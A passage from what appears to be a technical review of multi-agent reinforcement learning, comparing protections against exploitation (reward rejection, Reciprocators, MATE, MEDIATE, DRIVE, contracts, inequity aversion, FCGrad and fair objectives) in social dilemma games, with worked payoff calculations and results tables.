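The simplest protection is to let agents refuse payments, which LIO does not allow. Chelărescu gave LIO agents an extra choice, "reject reward", which an agent makes alongside its ordinary action. Rejecting discards every incentive sent to the agent at that step, so they cannot influence its learning. The giver still pays for them.

One LIO agent had kept working at a loss in Escape Room with a door prize of 1.1. This protection ended the exploitation, but it also ended the cooperation, because the agents failed to settle on a payment that made pulling the lever worthwhile. Both stayed at the start and got 0. The group lost little, since the best possible total in that game is 1.1 − 1 = 0.1.

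### Did refusal fail, or was the game too tight?

The small prize could explain the result by itself. Suppose the recipient randomly rejects a share ρ of payments, as an exploring agent does. For a payment of p, the giver then loses p but the recipient gains only (1 − ρ)p on average. Both gain only if (1 − ρ)p is above 1 and p is below 1.1, so ρ must be below 1/11, or about 9 percent. An agent that hasn't yet learned whether to accept or reject will reject about half the time.

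With the usual prize of 10, payments could be worthwhile for both giver and recipient even if the recipient rejected almost 90 percent of them, although LIO's limit of 2 per payment lowers that figure to 50 percent. Running the experiment with the larger prize and fixed roles would show whether agents that can refuse payments can still cooperate when there is more to share. Refunding rejected payments would also help, because the giver would no longer lose points while the recipient explores.

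However, a larger prize wouldn't help agents learn to reject low payments. LIO's payments are never negative, so rejecting one can never raise the recipient's reward at that step. Rejecting a low payment helps only after later policy updates, by keeping the recipient from learning to do the work. An ordinary learning rule doesn't account for that benefit, for the same reason that it does poorly at learning when to give.

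To address this, Chelărescu proposes that future work make the recipient look ahead as the giver does. The recipient would work out how accepting a payment would change its policy, then judge the payment by its own return under the new policy. A lever agent offered 0.5 could then see that accepting would lead it to do work that lowers its reward by 1. The thesis doesn't test this idea.

Refusal also does not protect a giver that pays too much, like the harvester in Cleanup that ended with −60. Under a spending limit that let it pay out only what it had earned from apples, that harvester could not have ended below 0. A recipient whose learning rule has low regret has some protection even without refusal, because its average loss from underpaid work shrinks towards zero.

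### Repaying help and harm

An agent can also respond to bad treatment through its ordinary actions. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators, which receive an internal bonus for returning help with help and harm with harm.

A Reciprocator first estimates how much each action changed the other side's prospects. The influence of agent i's action on agent j is

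$$VI_{i\to j}=Q_j(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i')\,Q_j(s,a_i',\mathbf a_{-i})$$

Here Q is the return that j can expect, and the sum is what j could expect on average, given how i usually behaves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other agent 2 points. If an agent cooperates half of the time, its partner expects 1 point from it on average, so cooperating has an influence of +1 and defecting has an influence of −1. (This ignores effects on later rounds.)

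The Reciprocator keeps a running balance B of what its partner has done for it, minus what it has done in return. Its bonus is the previous balance multiplied by the influence of its current action:

$$B_t=B_{t-1}+VI_{i\to rc}-VI_{rc\to i},\qquad r^{\text{bonus}}_t=B_{t-1}\cdot VI_{rc\to i}$$

Suppose the balance is 0 and both agents have been cooperating half of the time. The partner now cooperates while the Reciprocator defects, which raises the balance to 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets a bonus of 2 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects. Cooperating still earns it 1 point less in the game than defecting, so if the bonus has a weight of 1, it ends up 3 points better off by cooperating. If the partner had harmed it instead, the signs would be reversed and the bonus would favour defecting.

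Zhou and colleagues had different learners play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2. All of them learned from exact formulas for their returns.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Naive learner | LOLA | −1.52 | −1.30 |
| Naive learner | M-FOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |
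| Naive learner | Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| Reciprocator | LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| Reciprocator | M-FOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |

M-FOS, the shaper with the longest horizon, earned much more than a naive learner but only 0.08 more than a Reciprocator. The naive learner did far better with a Reciprocator than with either shaper. Reciprocators therefore resist extortion without taking advantage of simpler agents, at least in this version of the game.

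The results were less steady with sampled episodes. A Reciprocator taught a naive learner to cooperate, began to defect against it, then returned to cooperation, and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues trace this to the way the bonus measures influence. Once the naive learner cooperates 95 percent of the time, the Reciprocator already expects 1.9 of the 2 points, so another act of cooperation counts for only 0.1. The balance stops growing, the bonus fades, and the Reciprocator goes back to learning selfishly, now with a partner that reliably cooperates. It cooperates again only after its defections have made the partner less reliable. An agent built to reciprocate can thus exploit its partner for a while, much as a LIO giver stops rewarding a recipient that already does its work consistently.

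The second test was Coins, a game in which each agent has a colour. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Two Reciprocators learned to leave each other's coins alone and averaged about 8 points per 32 steps. The LOLA paper had reported about 2 for pairs of LOLA agents that had to model each other's policies. Against a naive learner, M-FOS did well by reaching coins first, while the Reciprocator led the naive learner to prefer coins of its own colour.

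This protection requires each agent to see the full state of the game and every agent's rewards. The designers also choose by hand how much the bonus counts. Zhou and colleagues update the estimate of a partner's usual behaviour slowly, because a partner could otherwise manipulate it. Even so, a partner that defected for long enough could make defection look normal, so a rare act of cooperation would count as a large favour.

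Zhou and colleagues tested only two-agent games without payments. In Escape Room, an agent at the door has no ordinary action that repays the agent at the lever. A Reciprocator at the lever would therefore build up a negative balance, which would discourage it from pulling again. But this effect would weaken as its pulling became predictable, so it might not stop an agent that had already settled at the lever.

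### Tokens and the need to agree on their size

Another approach builds the response into a protocol that all agents follow. In 2022, Thomy Phan and colleagues introduced Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which agents acknowledge each other's contributions with tokens that count as reward. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a handshake. An agent whose situation has improved sends a token to each neighbour. Each neighbour checks whether it is better off too, counting the token, and replies with a positive token if it is and a negative one if it isn't. A defector that sends tokens to its victims therefore gets a penalty back.

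Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, work out how large x has to be. With tokens, each agent gets R + 2x for mutual cooperation, a lone defector gets T − x, and a lone cooperator gets S + x. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

$$x\ge\max\left\{P-S,\;\frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues use, this gives a minimum of 1. The 2x that cooperators receive is not deducted from any agent's reward, so MATE adds reward to the system, as a gift budget does. If the agents had different owners, someone would have to fund the added reward.

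The token's value also has to suit the game. In tests for MEDIATE, Altmann and colleagues varied it between 0 and 8 in the game Coins with two, four and six agents. A value of 1 worked well with the usual rewards but failed when they scaled the rewards down, and tokens that were too large also reduced cooperation. The range of suitable values narrowed with more agents.

Unequal tokens made exploitation possible again. Cooperation fell when one agent used a larger token than the other, and fell further as the difference grew. Altmann and colleagues write that an agent with an oversized token can strongly influence one with a small token, which leads to a "manipulative form of cooperation".

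MEDIATE removes both problems by setting the token automatically. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it as its estimate of future returns changes. The agents then average their tokens using a cryptographic method that hides the individual values. The table shows the final share of coins that agents collected in their own colour, averaged over eight runs.

| Method | Two agents, scaled-down rewards | Six agents, usual rewards |
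|---|---|---|
| Naive learners | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| MEDIATE, each agent updates its own token | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| MEDIATE, all update the shared token | 0.93 | 0.50 |

In Harvest, the differences were small. The two versions of MEDIATE collected totals of 1,232 and 1,212, compared with 1,220 for naive learners.

MEDIATE assumes that agents report their tokens honestly, and Altmann and colleagues say tests against adversaries would be helpful. If three agents report 1 and a fourth reports 9, the shared token becomes 3. Because the individual values are hidden, the other agents can't see which agent raised it.

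### DRIVE and changing rewards

The 2026 method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), has no token to set. An agent whose latest result is at least as good as it had expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour j replies with the difference between its own average reward in the current stretch of training and the reward reported by agent i:

$$\Delta=\bar r_j-r_i$$

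If only agent i reports, its reward becomes r_i + Δ, and the neighbour's becomes r_j − Δ. With several neighbours, only the lowest reply counts, so the worst-treated neighbour determines the penalty.

When a defector gets 0 and its partner always gets −3, Δ is −3. The defector ends with −3 and its partner with 0, so their payoffs are swapped. Altmann and colleagues prove that this swap makes cooperation the better choice in every Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the other agent does.

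Since r_i + Δ equals the neighbour's average, a successful agent ends up with the average reward of its worst-off neighbour. The full swap therefore happens only after repeated exploitation. If two agents have cooperated so far, the victim's average is −1, and a first defection leaves the victim with −2 and the defector with −1, the same as it would have received by cooperating.

DRIVE adapts to changes in scale because it calculates every incentive from current rewards. To test this, Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards during training in four ways: steady growth, gradual decay, large steps and a damped wave. They ran each method 20 times on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and Harvest. Cooperation under DRIVE barely changed in the first three cases. It dipped when the wave brought all rewards close to zero, then recovered.

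LIO kept its level of cooperation in four-agent Coins but lost much of it in the other games. Its payments have a fixed limit, which makes such a decline likely. When rewards grow steadily, the loss from cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 1 to 5 over 4,000 stages of training. Halfway through, it passes 3, the largest payment LIO can make in this game, and after that no payment can make up for it. MATE's token of 1 is too small as soon as the rewards start to grow. When rewards did not change, MATE did about as well as DRIVE and was slightly more cooperative in 12-agent Harvest.

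### What happens when an agent breaks the protocol?

Altmann and colleagues consider a defector and a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma when one of them doesn't follow DRIVE. If the defector doesn't report its reward or the cooperator doesn't reply, the defector keeps its full gain and the cooperator keeps its full loss. They argue that an agent that stays silent gives up the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. But in the two-agent game, an agent gets 0 if it defects silently and −3 if it defects and reports, so it does better by staying silent as long as its partner keeps cooperating.

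Larger groups cope better with missing replies, because one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports, but they cope no better with defectors that stay silent. Altmann and colleagues accept that no scheme based on what agents report about themselves can punish an agent that defects and reports nothing.

False replies may be worse, since they give agents a new way to exploit others. Suppose two agents cooperate and get −1 each. One reports its reward honestly, and the other falsely claims an average of −11. Then Δ is −10, the honest agent ends with −11, and the liar ends with 9. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that false replies can bring unjustified penalties. If the rewards are real transfers, the liar also collects what the honest agent loses.

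DRIVE's swap suits games in which all agents can cooperate in the same way, as they can in all three games it was tested on. Escape Room requires different roles, and there the formula can reverse the unfairness. If one agent always pulls the lever and the other always takes the 10, Δ is −1 − 10 = −11, and the swap leaves the door agent with −1 and the lever agent with 10. The door agent would then do better to stay at the start. If the two took turns over many episodes, both would average 4.5, and the swap would give each agent 4.5 in either role. Whether agents would learn to take turns is an open question.

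### Contracts that the payer cannot revoke

An agent using LIO can change its payments after every update, and an agent in a token protocol can stop taking part. A contract removes this freedom. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward that depend on what happens in the game. It proves that if the game is fully observable and the agents have enough contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium (one in which each agent's plan remains its best choice at every point in the game) gives the group its highest total return. Standard learning algorithms also reached good outcomes with contracts in simple games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and in simulations of traffic and pollution.

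Contracts prevent the pay cut that makes LIO recipients vulnerable. Suppose the agents in Escape Room agree that whoever takes the prize pays the lever agent 2 points. The other agent then can't stop paying once the lever agent's policy has settled. The lever agent nets 1 point every time, so its learning continues to favour the lever.

A contract also differs from the binding offers in Jackson and Wilkie's model, which a player could change on its own to get a larger share. If a contract takes effect only when everyone accepts, an agent can't impose new terms on the others.

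Whoever proposes the contract still has most of the power over its terms. If the door agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and the lever agent would get 0 by rejecting it, the best offer is a payment just above 1. The lever agent accepts because it gains slightly, and the door agent keeps nearly all of the 9 points, yet Chelărescu's exploitation measure would be 0. If rejection would leave both agents rushing to a closed door, the lever agent would get −1 by rejecting, so it would accept even a payment just above 0.

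Contracts guarantee a large total payoff and protect an agent that judges offers correctly from ending up worse off, but they don't guarantee a fair split. That would require equal bargaining power or a rule limiting what a proposer may ask. Contracts also need an enforcer and a way to check whether their conditions have been met. A contract between two parties can still harm a third, as with the two firms that bound themselves to keep prices high.

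Contracts may not prevent exploitation if agents sign a new one for every episode. An agent that has learned to accept offers without much exploration could go on accepting while the terms get worse. A longer contract would prevent this, but it would also fix the payment before the agents know what the work is worth.

A 2024 journal paper by Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends the theory to games where agents see only part of the state. It finds that a wider choice of contracts leads to higher total returns there too, and it introduces a training method that addresses the difficulty of exploring many possible contracts. Both papers focus mainly on total returns. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, raise concerns about this focus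 in contracts, gifting and similar methods in general, and want agents to learn fairness directly.

### Envy and guilt

The best-known way to build fairness into an agent is inequity aversion, which Edward Hughes and colleagues adapted to sequential social dilemmas in 2018. An agent with N − 1 companions learns from

$$r_i'=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

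The first penalty applies when others are ahead and works like envy, while the second applies when the agent is ahead and works like guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0 while the other gets −3, so its reward after guilt is −3β, compared with −1 if it had cooperated. Guilt therefore stops it from defecting if β is above 1/3. The comparison in the DRIVE paper used a β of 0.05, far below this threshold, and inequity aversion failed in that game. A higher β might have worked, but how high it must be depends on the payoffs.

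Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents without guilt can exploit agents that have it. In Cleanup, a guilty agent gets less reward from its apples when it is ahead, so it gives up less reward by cleaning. An agent without guilt can keep eating and gets more apples because the river is cleaner. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that fair-minded agents in general may limit the harm they cause but cannot restrain others.

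An inequity-averse agent can still protect itself, because guilt applies only while the agent is ahead. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it still defects against a defector. The risk of exploitation is greater in games like Cleanup, where the agent works first and others can take the benefit later. The results can be good if all agents share the same preference. In the 2026 experiments with groups of three and seven, the poorest inequity-averse agent earned far more than the poorest benevolent one.

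### Balancing an agent's own return against the group's

Kim and Sycara leave the rewards alone and change how the agent learns from them. Their method, FCGrad, calculates two gradients for each agent. One shows how to change the policy to increase the agent's own return, and the other shows how to increase the average return of the group. If the two point in broadly the same direction, the agent follows a weighted mix. If they conflict, it checks whether its own expected return is below the group's average. An agent that is behind follows its own gradient, after removing the part that would harm the group:

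$$u=g-\frac{g\cdot h}{h\cdot h}\,h$$

Here g is the agent's own gradient, h is the group's, and u is the direction in which the agent changes its policy.

An agent that is ahead does the reverse and follows the group's gradient, after removing the part that would lower its own return.

Suppose an agent has two parameters, and its own gradient, (1, 0), conflicts with the group's, (−1, 1). If the agent is behind, the formula gives (0.5, 0.5). A small step in that direction raises the agent's own return and leaves the group's unchanged.

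Kim and Sycara tested this on three deliberately unequal games, with four training runs for each method. In Cleanup and Harvest, some of the four agents started closer to the apples. In Unfair Coins, 15 of every 16 coins were green, so the green agent had many more chances to score. The table shows the Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal returns.

| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
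| Maximise own return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Maximise group return | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Harvest, inequity aversion looks slightly fairer than FCGrad, but its agents earned less. In Cleanup, agents trained with FCGrad earned about as much on average as agents trained only for the group, and the poorest of them earned more than the poorest agent under any other method. Fairness barely reduced average earnings there because all four agents could share the work.

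Equalising returns lowers the total far more in Unfair Coins. If each agent collects only its own colour, the green agent earns about 0.94 points per coin and the red agent 0.06, for a total of 1. To equalise their returns, the red agent has to take about 23 percent of the green coins, and the green agent loses 2 points each time. Both then earn about 0.28, so the total falls by 44 percent. These figures assume that the agents collect every coin. If the green agent could instead give the red agent 0.44 points per coin, each would end with 0.5 and the total would stay at 1. Kim and Sycara don't count such payments towards fairness, because they measure only what agents earn from the task.

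FCGrad has a proof that every agent's return converges to the group average, provided that all agents use the method and that conflicts between the gradients keep recurring. An example from Escape Room suggests that these conditions aren't enough. Suppose an agent's policy has one parameter, the probability of pulling the lever, and its partner waits at the door. The agent's own gradient favors leaving the lever, while the group's favors pulling it. With only one parameter, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so removing the part of the agent's gradient that harms the group leaves nothing. The agent stops learning and keeps pulling the lever, getting −1 while its partner gets 10.

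### A fair objective

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), Xu, Braud and colleagues change the goal itself. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own return plus α times the logarithms of the others' returns. The logarithm makes a point worth more to an agent that has little, and when α is 1, all agents maximise the Nash product. For two-player dilemmas, they derive how altruistic the agents must be for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium:

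$$\alpha\ge\frac{\log T-\log R}{\log R-\log S}\qquad\text{if }T>R$$

Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so we have to add a constant to the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. If we add 4, so that T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the threshold for α is about 0.26. If we add 10, it is 0.42. Agents that added α times the other's return to their own would need an α of 0.5 in either case. The logarithmic goal therefore requires less altruism, but how much less depends on the arbitrary constant.

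The threshold makes mutual cooperation stable but leaves mutual defection stable too. With the first set of payoffs, two defectors have no reason to change until α reaches 1. This limits how far a selfish partner can exploit such an agent in this game, but it also means learning agents could remain stuck in defection.

In games with unequal roles, a fair objective can lead an agent to exploit itself. In Escape Room, for example, a selfish partner may always go to the door. With 2 added to each return, the other agent gets 2 and its partner gets 1 if the agent stays put, and they get 1 and 12 if it pulls the lever. Pulling the lever is better by the agent's own objective when α log 12 is greater than log 2, which is true for any α above about 0.28. The agent then accepts an actual return of −1 without any payment, because the game gives it no way to claim a share of the prize. An agent with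 a fair objective can choose only among the outcomes the game allows, and here an equal split requires a payment.

### The protections side by side

| Protection | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject-reward action | Work that pays less than it costs | One small game (Chelărescu) | Cooperation stopped, and overpaying givers remain exposed |
| Reciprocators | Extortion by more advanced learners | Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins (Zhou and colleagues) | Needs others' rewards, and returns to defection at times |
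| MATE and MEDIATE | Defection, and with MEDIATE also unequal or unsuitable tokens | Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and Harvest | Adds reward from outside, and relies on honest reports |
| DRIVE | Defection when the scale of rewards changes | Proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and tests in three games | Silent defectors escape, and false replies can take reward from honest agents |
| Binding contracts | Pay cuts after the recipient has learned to work | Proof about the total return, and tests in several games | Needs enforcement, and the proposer can take most of the gain |
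| Inequity aversion | Unequal returns | Sequential dilemmas, with mixed results | Depends on its settings, and agents without guilt can take advantage |
| FCGrad | Unequal returns from the task | Three games, four runs each (Kim and Sycara) | All agents must use it, and equality can reduce the total |
| Logarithmic fair objective | Large totals with very unequal shares | Threshold for two-player dilemmas (Xu and colleagues) | Depends on the zero point, and can lead to unpaid work |
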